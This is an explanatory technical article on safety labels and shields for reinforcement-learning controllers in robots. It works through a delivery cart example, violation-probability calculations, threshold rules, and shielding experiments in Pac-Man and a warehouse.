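# Binary, probabilistic and fuzzy safety labels for actions in learned control

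## Learned controllers, unsafe states and shields

A safety label records whether a machine can safely take a given action in a given situation, or how dangerous the action is. Engineers attach these labels to the actions of learned controllers, programs that have learned by trial and error to operate a robot, a vehicle or an industrial plant. The label may be a yes or no, a probability, an interval, or a degree of a vague quality such as "near the edge". A separate component, the shield, blocks or replaces actions according to their labels.

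Many of these controllers are trained by reinforcement learning. At each step the program, called the agent, observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over many rounds it learns a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible. *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* (Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues, 2026) describes such a controller on a four-legged robot with wheels for feet. Neural networks take in joint readings, motion-sensor signals and a speed command, and output target angles for twelve leg joints and target speeds for four wheels. The robot travelled about 2.8 km on its own, over sidewalks, through a park and on stairs.

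An agent has no data on where an action leads until it has tried it, so the training procedure sometimes makes it depart from the best action found so far. This is called exploration, and it sometimes ends in a crash. Matsuzawa and colleagues trained their robot in simulation because learning takes too many trials to be practical on the real machine. When a simulated robot fell and failed to advance, the software moved it to easier ground.

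Subtracting reward for each accident can reduce accidents but doesn't guarantee safety. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, a review in *Communications of the ACM*, note that even an agent that has stopped exploring and takes the action it rates best may still choose an unsafe one. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, show this on a small simulated grid with slippery tiles next to lava. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for slipping into the lava. Without a shield, it kept slipping into the lava throughout training but still reached a reasonable average reward, because occasional accidents lower the average only slightly.

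### A delivery cart at two crossings

Delivery robots are well suited to studying the problem. Lee, Bjelonic and colleagues (2024, *Learning Robust Autonomous Navigation and Locomotion for Wheeled-Legged Robots*) sent one through a district of Zurich on mock deliveries totalling 8.3 km. One neural network set the robot's speed and direction, and another moved its legs and wheels. The team stopped the robot when children stood in its path, although they thought it would most likely have steered around the children. Swiss-Mile, a company from the same university laboratory, later renamed itself RIVR, and Amazon bought it in March 2026 (Wessling, 2026, *Amazon acquires robotic doorstep delivery provider RIVR*).

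A much simpler cart is enough for reasoning about labels. It starts at crossing A, where it can take a narrow ledge, with a 5% chance of falling, or a detour with no risk. If it doesn't fall, it reaches crossing B, where it can take a second ledge, with a 10% chance of falling, or another detour with no risk. The ledges save time, so a controller rewarded for speed will tend to choose them. The operator accepts a 10% chance of a fall per run.

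A Markov decision process (MDP) represents this in a form a computer can use. It consists of a set of states the system can be in, a set of actions and, for each state-action pair (a state and an action the system could take there), the probabilities of the next state. The cart's whole MDP can be written in four lines.

| State | Action | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Crossing A | Ledge | Fallen 5%, crossing B 95% |
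| Crossing A | Detour | Crossing B 100% |
| Crossing B | Ledge | Fallen 10%, delivered 90% |
| Crossing B | Detour | Delivered 100% |

"Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A cart at crossing B is in the same state whether it came by the ledge or by the detour, and the model does not record the risk the cart took on the way.

A policy is the rule a controller uses to pick its actions. The cart has four policies that always take the same action at a given crossing, such as "ledge at A, detour at B". It has infinitely many others, because a policy can also choose at random, for example by taking the first ledge with probability 0.5. Some policies also depend on the history, and take the second ledge only if the cart avoided the first.

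Someone has to mark "fallen" as the unsafe state, because the probabilities don't determine which states are unsafe. Some requirements, such as "keep the valve open for at least three seconds", apply to a stretch of time rather than a single state. A modeller can add a timer to the state and then mark as unsafe any state in which the valve has closed too early.

The action that makes an accident unavoidable often comes well before the accident. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and after each switch the valve must keep its setting for three seconds. The shield blocks the valve from opening once the level is above 93 litres. At 94 litres the tank is not yet full, but three seconds of inflow with no outflow could add 6 litres and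 fill it, so a label based only on the current level would come too late.

The horizon is the number of steps over which an unsafe state counts against an action, and it has to be chosen separately. For the cart it is two steps, the length of a run. The choice is harder for machines that keep running, because small risks accumulate. An unavoidable hazard with a 1 in 1,000 chance of occurring at every step has a 63% chance of occurring within 1,000 steps, and it is practically certain to occur eventually. With an infinite horizon, nearly every action in such a system therefore looks unsafe. Könighofer and colleagues suggest using the mission time, the expected battery life or the time that a safety procedure needs.

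### Labels on state-action pairs

A safety label is a function on state-action pairs. A binary label assigns each pair 0 or 1, say 0 for safe and 1 for unsafe, while a graded label assigns any value in [0,1]. The label depends on both the state and the action, since driving along a ledge may be harmless for an empty cart but dangerous for a loaded one, and a cart at a crossing can have both a risky and a safe way to continue.

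Pranger and Könighofer use a graded label, the risk of a state-action pair. This is the probability of reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action now and acts as safely as possible from then on. For the cart, the risk is 0.05 for the ledge at A, 0.10 for the ledge at B and 0 for both detours. A threshold makes the label binary, and an action counts as safe if its risk does not exceed that threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, only the ledge at B is unsafe, and with 0.10 all four pairs are safe.

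Taking either ledge alone keeps the run within the accepted 10%, but a policy that takes both exceeds it. Each label is correct, but no single label shows the danger of the combination. This is because each label is based on the cart acting "as safely as possible from then on", and a cart that goes on to take the second ledge is not doing so.

### Before the choice or after it

A shield can act before or after the controller chooses an action. A pre-shield gives the controller a list of allowed actions to choose from. A post-shield checks the label of the chosen action and replaces the action if the label does not permit it. With the threshold at 0.05, a pre-shield at crossing B would list only the detour. A post-shield would let the controller choose the ledge, but would then replace that choice with the detour.

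Both are supposed to interfere as little as possible. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the shielded policy so that it chooses the same action as the original policy whenever that action is allowed. A shield that blocks few actions, and so leaves many policies unchanged, is called permissive.

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows how to convert a pre-shield into a post-shield and vice versa. The pre-shield derived from a post-shield lists the choices that the post-shield would leave unchanged. The post-shield derived from a pre-shield executes any choice on the list and replaces any other with a safe one. The two placements differ in how they affect learning and in how much work they take to install.

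A pre-shield needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions. Several common algorithms have versions that do, but others do not. A post-shield works with any algorithm and with an already trained controller, so it is the obvious option for someone who receives a finished controller from a supplier.

During training, though, a post-shield can distort what the agent learns. Suppose the agent picks the ledge, the shield sends the cart by the detour instead, and the program credits the resulting reward to the ledge. The agent's estimate for the ledge then reflects the detour's reward. Könighofer and colleagues advise crediting the reward to the action the cart took. Alshiekh and colleagues consider giving the rejected action either a penalty or the same reward as its replacement. Under both treatments, the shield has to stay in place after training because the final policy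 may still contain unsafe choices. They also let the agent submit a ranked list of actions, from which the shield executes the first safe one, keeping the correction close to the agent's original choice.

When no action meets the safety threshold, the shield of Pranger and Könighofer falls back on the actions with the lowest available risk. This is sensible, but the threshold then no longer indicates how much danger the machine is in, so the logs should record when this happens.

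### Where shields came from

Before the idea was used in machine learning, control theorists had worked since the 1980s on supervisors that disable certain actions of a lower-level controller. In 2015 Roderick Bloem and co-workers proposed attaching a "shield" to a system to enforce safety properties while it runs. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the proposal to reinforcement learning in a paper that circulated in 2017 and appeared at a conference in 2018. They described both placements and tested them on grid worlds, a simulated car, a video game and the water tank. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. The shielded car never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded one, which was still crashing when the simulation ended. In the video game, the shield prevented safety violations but did not change the score.

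Könighofer and colleagues list shielding as one of three approaches to safe reinforcement learning. The others are to change the reward so that it favours safe actions, and to add a second quantity, called a cost, that the agent must keep low. In their demonstration, a simulated drone delivers packages while a second drone is assumed to be trying to hit it. The unshielded agent eventually learned to avoid collisions, so the lava result does not hold everywhere, but it had many collisions first. The shielded agent had none and learned the task in a fraction of the time.

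These are small simulated worlds, and in several of them the shield's model matched the environment exactly, so the experiments give little evidence of what happens when the model is inaccurate. Practical applications have also lagged behind theory. They began with computer games and have only recently reached robotics and driving. Könighofer and colleagues report methods that handle billions of states, but Pranger and Könighofer say their own software is limited to small state spaces because it stores every state explicitly. They add that many people who train agents lack expertise in the specialised languages that shield builders use to write their models.

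The deeper difficulty is obtaining an accurate model, because a shield's guarantee holds only within its model of the world. If the model leaves out ice on the ledge, the shield will let the cart onto the ice. Könighofer's talk at ECOOP (2026), a programming conference, starts from the assumption that the world model is accurate, then covers recent attempts to learn such models from data.

### Chance and ignorance

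A model can be uncertain in two ways, which Badings, Simão and colleagues (2023) illustrate with a car in *Decision-making under uncertainty*. Outcome randomness, or aleatoric uncertainty, is chance in the system itself, which more data does not remove. The same force applied repeatedly to the car will not produce the same speed each time, because of many small influences that nobody can track. Model uncertainty, or epistemic uncertainty, is ignorance of the true dynamics, which more data reduces. For example, the car has one definite mass, which may be known only to lie between 950 and 1,050 kg, and a better scale would determine it.

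The transition probabilities in an MDP express outcome randomness. If they are estimates, there is also model uncertainty. For example, the 5% chance of a fall at the cart's first ledge could be estimated from two falls in 40 passes or from 200 in 4,000. The second record supports the figure far better, but the label would be "0.05" either way. More passes would show the operator whether the true figure is nearer 2% or 12%, but not whether the next cart will fall.

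The distinction matters in practice because policies can be sensitive to errors in these numbers. Benyamine, Grand-Clément and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for Epistemic Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes*, call it well documented that a policy may do much worse than expected when the transition probabilities are wrong, and they name healthcare and vehicle routing as fields where the consequences can be serious. The cart has little margin for error. If the second ledge's true risk is 12%, taking it breaks the operator's limit even after a riskless detour at A.

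Anyone labelling the cart's four state-action pairs must decide what the label asserts, including what it assumes about later actions. If they know the dynamics, they can calculate the violation probability, which is the chance of reaching an unsafe state within the horizon under that assumption. They must then reconcile labels for single crossings with a limit that applies to the whole run. If nobody knows the 5% and 10% figures, they must estimate them from counted passes or, for a machine whose position and speed vary continuously, from a learned model of its motion. Some safety knowledge comes as rules, such as "no ledges in the wet". The facts in a rule may carry a probability (it is probably wet) or a fuzzy degree (the cart is rather near the edge), which mean different things and combine differently. Someone must also check the labels by taking the actions labelled 5% and counting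 whether about one in twenty ends in a fall.

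## Deciding what a safety label should say

A "yes" for the ledge at A means the cart may take it. A probability of 0.05 means about one attempt in twenty ends in a fall. A fuzzy degree, such as 0.8 for "near the edge", describes how well the words fit the cart's position and doesn't indicate how often it will fall. The yes-or-no label carries the least information, but it is enough for a shield in one important case.

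### Zero tolerance

If the operator accepts no falls at all, the labeler has to find the safe states, from which the controller can avoid an accident forever regardless of random outcomes. An action gets a yes if every state it could lead to next is safe, and a no otherwise. Both of the cart's crossings are safe states because a detour is always available. The detours therefore get a yes, and the ledges get a no because the cart could fall.

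A shield that enforces these labels prevents every accident in the model. A run that starts in a safe state moves only to other safe states, each with at least one allowed action, so the controller never gets stuck. The shield is also maximally permissive, meaning that it leaves every policy that obeys the zero-tolerance rule unchanged. It blocks an action only if the action could lead to a state from which no later choice rules out an accident, and a policy that takes such an action breaks the rule. Alshiekh and colleagues proved both properties. Heck and colleagues show that zero tolerance is a special case, because for any accepted accident probability strictly between 0 and 1, some MDP has no shield that is both safe and maximally permissive.

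The second property holds only relative to the model. In Alshiekh and colleagues' water tank model, the outflow can drop to zero at any time, so the shield keeps the valve shut at 94 litres. If the building actually always drew half a litre a second, three seconds of filling would bring the tank to at most 98.5 litres, and the shield would be blocking a harmless action.

Labels of this kind are easy to check. An auditor needs to know what can happen after each action but not how likely it is, and can go through the pairs one at a time. Könighofer and colleagues say that one reason to use a model without probabilities is a shortage of data for estimating them.

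*Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Pranger and colleagues, 2025) argues that people often find a shield's decisions about which actions are safe as opaque as the decisions of the controller it guards. Most shields are large lookup tables that give no reasons, and even the water tank needs a model with 602 states. The paper adds decision trees that are several orders of magnitude smaller than the table. In its example, a vehicle at position 3 wants to keep its speed with an obstacle at position 7. One tree shows that only braking is safe within 5 metres of an obstacle. Another shows that if the vehicle kept its speed, it would reach position 5, where even braking would lead to a collision within two steps.

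### When every action carries some risk

If each detour has a small hazard, say a 1 in 1,000 chance that a car hits the cart, then all four state-action pairs can lead to an accident, and every label becomes "no" under zero tolerance. The cart still has to act, but the labels don't help it choose. At crossing B, the detour with its risk of 0.001 gets the same label as the ledge with its risk of 0.10.

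Könighofer and colleagues describe a drone that flies between buildings in a wind that can push it off course. From one cell beside a building, moving north or east could end in the wall, so the zero-tolerance method classes the cell as dangerous, and would do so even if the gust came once in a million flights. Rare sensor and motor failures pose a similar problem, because a model is too optimistic if it assumes these parts never fail and too pessimistic to be useful if it assumes they always do.

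Accepting some risk makes more actions available but doesn't remove the difficulty. Rieder and colleagues sort states by how many of their actions stay under the risk threshold. A state is safe if all of them do, critical if only some do, and dangerous if none do. A fourth category, unsafe, is for states where the violation has already happened. With a threshold of 0.05 and the original riskless detours, crossing A is safe and crossing B is critical. In a dangerous state, the usual fallback is to take the least risky action, which requires the risk values used to assign the labels.

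### Four choices behind a probability

A violation probability is defined only for a given violation event, horizon, assumption about later actions, and model. In Pranger and Könighofer's software, the user specifies all four in a few lines of code, by supplying a model file and a query for the minimum probability of reaching a state marked "unsafe" within 15 steps. Using the minimum assumes that later actions will be the safest ones.

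Changing that assumption alone can change the cart's labels considerably. The table shows the probability of a fall by the end of the run under three versions of the assumption.

| State-action pair | Safest action later | Riskiest action later | Ledge at B half the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ledge at A | 0.05 | 0.145 | 0.0975 |
| Detour at A | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Ledge at B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
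| Detour at B | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 0.145 is the chance of falling at A (0.05) plus the chance of getting past A and then falling at B (0.95 × 0.10). The labels for crossing B are the same in every column because the run ends there.

With the threshold at the operator's limit of 10%, the labels in the first column still allow both ledges in one run. Those in the second column block the ledge at A, so no run can exceed 10%, but the shield also rejects the policy "ledge at A, detour at B", whose risk is only 5%. The labels in the third column are based on the controller's current policy and narrowly allow the ledge at A. If the controller later learns to take the ledge at B every time, the true risk rises to 0.145 while the stored label stays at 0.0975. Labels based on the current policy therefore need recalculating whenever the policy changes.

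The gap between the best and worst assumptions widens as runs get longer. In a three-stage example by Heck and colleagues, the probability of an accident is 0.1 under the safest policy and 0.271 under the most dangerous one.

The label also depends on the horizon, the definition of a violation and the model. With a horizon of one step, the ledge at A has a label of 0.05 and the detour 0, whatever the cart does later. If the operator counts a wheel over the edge as a violation, the figures for the ledges go up even though the cart drives as before. A model based on dry weather will give figures that are too low in the rain. The model also has to represent other people and machines, either as acting randomly or as opponents. Pranger and Könighofer offer both options, and the second gives the risk under the most hostile behaviour the model allows.

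Zero-tolerance labels depend on the same four choices. They assume an infinite horizon, the safest later actions and a model in which an opponent picks the outcome. If an opponent decided whether the cart fell, both ledges would have a risk of 1 and both detours a risk of 0.

### Where the threshold comes in

At each crossing the cart either takes the ledge or doesn't, so every graded label becomes a yes or no before the cart moves. Systems differ in how much information they discard before that point. Pranger and Könighofer calculate the risk of every state-action pair once, before training, and store the numbers. They apply the threshold afterwards, and the agent never receives the numbers. They trained agents on their lava grid with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001. Each threshold kept the agent a certain distance from the lava, and both led to few accidents.

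Someone who stores only a yes or no at a threshold of 0.05 has to repeat the calculation to find out what 0.10 would allow. Storing the numbers also lets an operator change the threshold during use. Könighofer and colleagues suggest tightening the threshold when the agent's new behaviour brings it close to unsafe regions, and relaxing it as the agent becomes more proficient. The labels' measured error rates are another reason to change the threshold.

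When a label rules out an action, the system needs another action to carry out. In *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022) reviewed 47 works that give hard safety guarantees and found three ways of supplying that other action. Suppose the cart can steer up to 30 degrees either way, the shield has verified only angles up to 10 degrees, and the controller asks for 24 degrees to the right.

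- Replacement substitutes an action that need not resemble the request, such as a random angle from the verified range or a prepared emergency manoeuvre.
- Projection picks the closest verified action, here 10 degrees to the right.
- Masking restricts the controller to verified actions from the start. For a continuous quantity like steering, Krasowski and colleagues do this by shrinking the whole range proportionally, which turns 24 degrees into 8.

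The experiments compared the three methods on an inverted pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, using five learning algorithms with ten random seeds each. None of the protected controllers violated the safety rules, but the unprotected ones still did after their performance levelled off. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened least. Masking may have been at a disadvantage, because this version works only if the verified range has the same centre as the full range.

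One of their results goes against Könighofer and colleagues' advice to credit the reward to the executed action. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook that teaches masking for discrete actions and projection for continuous ones, gives the same advice. In the quadrotor experiment, following this advice helped with projection but reduced performance with replacement. Crediting the controller's original choice and subtracting a penalty for each intervention worked best with both. Two small control tasks aren't enough to settle which crediting rule is better, but they are a good reason to test the rule on one's own system.

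### "Unknown" as a third label

The survey labels an action 1 if the shield has verified it as safe and 0 otherwise. A 0 can therefore mean that the action is dangerous, or that it is harmless but the check was too coarse to verify it. These checks usually overestimate how far the machine could stray, so they never approve a dangerous action but do reject some harmless ones.

It is sensible to block both dangerous and unverified actions while the machine is running. But the difference matters to anyone trying to improve the labels, because a finer calculation or more data may show that an unverified action is safe, while the same effort on a truly dangerous action is wasted. Keeping "unknown" as a separate label preserves this information.

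A shield can also treat the unknown as safe without anyone noticing. Alshiekh and colleagues compute their labels by solving a game between the controller and its environment. If the environment does something the model rules out, the controller wins automatically, because the guarantee covers only environments that fit the model. An operator should log every such event, because it shows that the model is wrong and the labels no longer guarantee anything.

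Two methods from 2022 learn yes-or-no labels from experience, and they treat state-action pairs whose safety is unknown in opposite ways. SABRE, the algorithm in *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback* (Bennett, Misra and Kallus, 2022), forbids them. It is meant for cases such as a cleaning robot whose owner can tell whether an action is safe but can't score how safe it is. SABRE starts with a set of candidate rules for telling safe actions from unsafe ones and discards each rule that contradicts a label from the owner. The robot may take an action only if all the remaining rules call it safe, but it earns a reward for reaching states where the rules disagree. Between runs, it asks the owner about those states, and the answers eliminate more rules.

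In a small simulated task with four actions and runs of five steps, SABRE took no unsafe actions in 7,000 runs. It requested labels for about 0.2% of the state-action pairs it encountered and learned a nearly optimal policy. A standard algorithm learned a policy that was about as good but took many unsafe actions while learning. SABRE's guarantee holds only if the true rule is among the candidates and the robot knows at least one policy that is always safe, such as standing still.

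Bennett and colleagues also show that yes-or-no answers lose information. Suppose an expert calls driving 40 cm from the edge safe and driving 10 cm from it unsafe. Whether the distances in between are safe remains unknown. If the expert had given numerical scores, even slightly inaccurate ones, a line through them would have located the boundary much more precisely. To label an action with a 5% risk, the expert also has to decide privately whether that risk is acceptable, so nobody can adjust the threshold later.

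Shperberg, Liu and Stone (2022), in *Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects*, allow every state-action pair not yet known to be catastrophic. Their agent stores each catastrophic pair in a table and never repeats it. They tested this on a grid where lava appeared at random, with a reward of 10 for reaching the goal and −1,000 for stepping into lava. Only their algorithm learned the optimal policy. Every other algorithm repeated at least one mistake within 200 runs, and the only two versions that made mistakes less often did so because they hardly moved. Ten agents sharing a table reached the optimal policy about ten times faster than agents with separate tables.

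The method assumes that the agent learns which action caused the catastrophe, and it suits actions that always have the same outcome. If the cart had only its own falls to learn from, it would have an 87% chance of falling at the first ledge at least once in 40 attempts. After a single fall, the table would permanently block the ledge for the whole fleet. Given enough runs, it would also block a detour with a risk of 1 in 1,000, and eventually everything, just as zero tolerance does.

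More recent methods mostly learn how the system behaves and derive the labels from that. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a shield that allows only policies that are safe under every model still compatible with the data. It also shows that shields based on a single best estimate of each probability can violate safety. The shield in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* changes continually as new data arrive, which creates a conflict between staying safe and exploring enough to improve the model. Like SABRE, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) requires a safe starting point. The user must supply a region and a set of actions that keep the system inside it with at least a stated probability at each step.

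### Severity

A violation probability gives every unsafe state the same weight. Shperberg and colleagues distinguish only between catastrophic mistakes and suboptimal ones. A self-driving car may try awkward acceleration many times, but once it has hit the car in front, it should never do so again. Their table contains only catastrophic mistakes and gives them all the same weight.

Suppose a fall from the ledge at A drops the cart into a canal and destroys it, at a cost of €4,000, while a fall at B lands it on a lawn and causes €50 of damage. The ledge at A is half as dangerous as the ledge at B if we measure danger by the probability of a violation (5% against 10%), but 40 times as dangerous if we measure it by expected damage (€200 against €5).

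Expected damage, however, requires a price for every kind of accident, including an injured pedestrian, and it treats 80 falls onto the lawn as equal to one in the canal. An operator who doesn't accept that equivalence can give each pair a separate label for each kind of accident, with its own threshold. A limit of 1% for the canal and 10% for the lawn would block the ledge at A and allow the one at B. The labels can also be of different kinds. Falling onto the lawn can have a probability, while hitting a pedestrian can have a strict yes or no, as long as the cart always has an action that rules out hitting one.

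## Computing violation probabilities when the dynamics are known

The cart's labels are easy to work out by hand because it has only two crossings and nothing else moves. When other machines share the space, there are too many situations to work through by hand, so a program has to do the calculation. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2020; first posted in 2018) describes a method that learns how the other agents move, ignores whatever doesn't affect safety, calculates the lowest achievable violation probability for each action, and blocks actions that are too risky compared with the safest one. The paper tests the method on Pac-Man, an arcade game in which the player collects dots in a maze while ghosts give chase, and on a simulated warehouse full of forklifts.

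### Building the model

Jansen and colleagues watched each ghost in small mazes and counted how often it took each path. They grouped the counts by the player's zone, such as near or far, north or south, which assumes that a ghost reacts to the player's approximate distance and direction and not to the exact square. Dividing each count by the total for its zone gives a probability. If a ghost turned left in 70 of 100 observations with the player nearby to the west, the model gives it a 70% chance of turning left in that situation. Using zones reduces the data needed and lets the same ghost model work in a maze of a different shape. The probabilities are estimates, but the rest of the calculation treats them as exact.

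A full model of Pac-Man also has to record which dots remain, because the reward depends on them. Each dot is either there or gone, so every dot doubles the number of states. But the dots don't affect whether a ghost catches the player, so the safety model contains only the positions of the player and the ghosts, and whose turn it is. For the classic maze, this reduces the model from about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹². The agent still trains in the full game.

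### The recursion

The violation probability of an action depends on the states it can lead to, and theirs depends on the states after them. Value iteration, a standard method for MDPs, deals with this by working backwards from the end of the horizon. Let V(s, k) be the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state from state s within k steps. Let Q(s, a, k) be the same probability if the first action is a, and let P(s′ | s, a) be the probability that a leads from s to s′. Then:

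- V(s, k) = 1 for every k if s is unsafe
- V(s, 0) = 0 for every other state
- Q(s, a, k) = the sum, over all next states s′, of P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′, k − 1)
- V(s, k) = the smallest Q(s, a, k) among the actions available in s, if s is not unsafe

Q is the label. By choosing the smallest Q in the last line, we assume that all later actions are the safest ones. If we chose the largest instead, we would assume the riskiest later actions, and the label for the ledge at A would be 0.145.

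If the detours carry no risk, the first pass gives the same labels for the cart as before, and the second pass changes nothing. Later passes do change the labels if each detour has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an accident.

| State-action pair | One step left | Two steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Ledge at A | 0.05 | 0.05095 |
| Detour at A | 0.001 | 0.001999 |
| Ledge at B | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Detour at B | 0.001 | 0.001 |

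With one step left, each label is the hazard of a single move, and the lowest label at crossing B is 0.001. The second pass uses this value to compute the labels at crossing A. The ledge at A has a 0.05 chance of an immediate fall and a 0.95 × 0.001 chance of a safe crossing followed by an accident on the detour at B, so its label is 0.05095. The label for the detour at A is 0.001 + 0.999 × 0.001 = 0.001999.

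### Stopping too early

For a horizon of ten steps, ten passes give the exact answer. An infinite horizon has no last step to work back from, so the program repeats the passes until the values settle. As *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) explains, the values approach the true probability from below. A program that stops too soon therefore underestimates the probability of a violation.

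Suppose a cart faces the unavoidable 1 in 1,000 hazard from earlier at every step, so an accident is certain in the long run. The first pass gives 0.001 and the second 0.001999. A program that stops once the values change by less than 0.001 would stop here and put the probability of an accident at 0.2% instead of 100%. According to *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions*, nobody knew a reliable stopping rule until a few years before that paper, and all the available software offered no guarantee.

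The remedy is a second calculation that starts high and comes down. The true value lies between the two, and the program stops when the gap is small enough. *Sound Value Iteration* (2018) describes this method, called interval iteration, which gives a result to any precision the user chooses. For the cart with the constant hazard, the upper value would still be 1 when the lower one was 0.002, so the program would keep going. The upper value can also get stuck too high when the system can circle among the same states forever, as *Monte Carlo Tree Search for Verifying Reachability in Markov Decision Processes* (2018) points out, so software has to treat such loops separately. Pranger and Könighofer added methods with guaranteed precision for games against an opponent, and their software now uses guaranteed methods by default. Anyone who receives infinite-horizon labels from another tool should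 ask what stopping rule it used.

### Relative, additive and absolute thresholds

Jansen and colleagues compare each action with the safest one available in the same state. They choose a number δ between 0 and 1, and the shield allows an action if

δ × (violation probability of the action) ≤ (violation probability of the safest action).

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions. With δ = 0.5, it allows actions with up to twice the risk of the safest one, and with δ = 0.01, up to 100 times. With δ = 0, it blocks nothing. A higher δ is therefore stricter, whereas a higher risk threshold is more lenient. The paper's introduction describes δ as a limit on how much an action may increase the violation probability, which could be misread as a limit on the difference, but the definition uses a ratio.

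The rule does not work as intended on the original cart, where the detours have no risk. The right-hand side is 0 at both crossings, while δ × 0.05 and δ × 0.10 are above 0 for any positive δ, so the shield blocks both ledges however small δ is. It would also block a ledge with a one in a billion chance of a fall. Wherever a riskless action exists, the rule blocks every action that has any risk, and changing δ to another positive value has no effect.

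If the detours are slightly more dangerous, however, with a risk of 0.001 each, δ = 0.01 allows both ledges. At crossing B, 0.01 × 0.10 is exactly 0.001, and at crossing A, 0.01 × 0.05095 is well below 0.001999. Once the safest action has a risk of 1% or more, this δ blocks no actions.

Heck and colleagues prove that the rule can be too strict or too lenient for every δ and every accepted accident probability strictly between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, no policy exceeds the accepted probability, but the shield still blocks an action because a riskless one exists. In the other, the safest action just meets the accepted probability, and the shield also allows an action that exceeds it.

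An additive margin avoids the problem with zero. The shield allows an action if its violation probability is at most the margin above the safest action's. An absolute threshold, used for the cart so far, does not depend on the safest action's probability. The table shows which actions each rule allows at crossing B, including during a storm that raises the risk to 0.15 on the detour and 0.25 on the ledge.

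| Rule | Detour 0, ledge 0.10 | Detour 0.001, ledge 0.10 | Detour 0.15, ledge 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative, δ = 0.01 | Detour | Both | Both |
| Additive, margin 0.10 | Both | Both | Both |
| Absolute, threshold 0.10 | Both | Both | Neither |

Only the absolute threshold responds to the storm, but it leaves the cart with no permitted action. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) prefers a relative threshold because the safest action always passes. With an absolute threshold, the shield has to fall back to the safest action when none passes. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* combine two of the rules, using an absolute threshold where some action meets it and an additive margin, κ, where none does. In the storm, κ = 0.05 would allow only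 the detour, while κ = 0.10 would also allow the ledge. A large κ gives the controller more freedom in the states where the machine is already in most danger, so it makes sense to keep κ small.

A ratio can still work if it compares the probabilities of staying safe. If the detours are riskless, the ledge at B has a 0.90 chance of staying safe and the detour has a 1.00 chance, so a rule that requires at least 90% of the best available chance would allow the ledge. Whenever a riskless action exists, this rule gives the same result as an absolute threshold of 0.10 on the probability of a violation.

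Heck and colleagues tested the relative and additive rules on a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery grids and a battery-powered device that serves incoming requests. All four tasks have a policy with no risk, so the relative shield allowed only riskless actions at every δ. The additive shield often did the same or blocked nothing. On the battery task, a controller trained only for reward had a 47.9% chance of a violation both without a shield and with the additive shield at an accepted probability of 1%. None of these rules accounts for the risk already taken in a run, so none can guarantee a limit for the whole run.

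### Pac-Man and the warehouse

In the Pac-Man experiment, the agent earned 10 points per dot, lost 1 point per step, gained 500 for clearing the maze and lost 500 when a ghost caught it. Jansen and colleagues trained it for 300 games with and without a shield that used the relative rule and a horizon of ten steps. The results come from the training games, in which the agent picked a random action 5% of the time.

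| Maze | Ghosts | Win rate, no shield | Win rate, shield | Average score, no shield | Average score, shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.84 | −360 | 535 |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | 0.04 | 0.40 | −196 | 254 |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.07 | −221 | −41 |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −129 | 340 |

A game ended only when the player cleared the maze or a ghost caught it, so a ghost still caught the shielded player in about 16% of games in the smallest maze and in practically all games in the largest. The average score in the largest maze rose anyway, because the player survived long enough to collect many more dots.

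The warehouse experiment tested how much of the map needs a shield. One forklift had to collect packages from shelves and take them to the exit without hitting other forklifts. The shield covered only the crossings nearest the exit, where all the forklifts converge. *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Probabilistic Shields* (2020), the conference version of the paper, gives a win rate of 0.16 without a shield, 0.31 with two shielded crossings, 0.59 with four and 0.71 with eight. Shielding more than eight made little difference. Someone with limited computing time can therefore start by shielding the places where machines meet.

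The comparison probably overstates the shield's benefit somewhat. The agents were simple learners that based their choices on a few features. In Pac-Man these were the distance to the nearest dot, whether a collision was imminent and whether a ghost was one step away. An agent with a better view of the maze would have avoided more ghosts by itself. The shield also lowered δ whenever the agent stopped making progress. Jansen and colleagues don't report which values it used, so we can't tell how many of the remaining captures came from actions that a stricter shield would have blocked.

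### What a ten-step horizon misses

Jansen and colleagues looked only ten steps ahead for three reasons. Over an infinite horizon, the violation probability in such games is often 1 whatever the player does. Errors in the learned ghost model also accumulate as the horizon grows, and a short horizon leaves far fewer states to examine. But looking ten steps ahead was not enough to prevent three or four ghosts from encircling the player.

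The same thing can happen to the cart. Suppose it can enter a one-way alley where the twelfth step crosses an unavoidable ledge with a 20% chance of a fall. At the entrance, the ten-step label is 0 because the ledge lies beyond the horizon. Two steps later, the label rises to 0.20, but the cart can't turn back. With a twelve-step horizon, the label at the entrance would have been 0.20, and a shield with a threshold of 0.10 would have kept the cart out.

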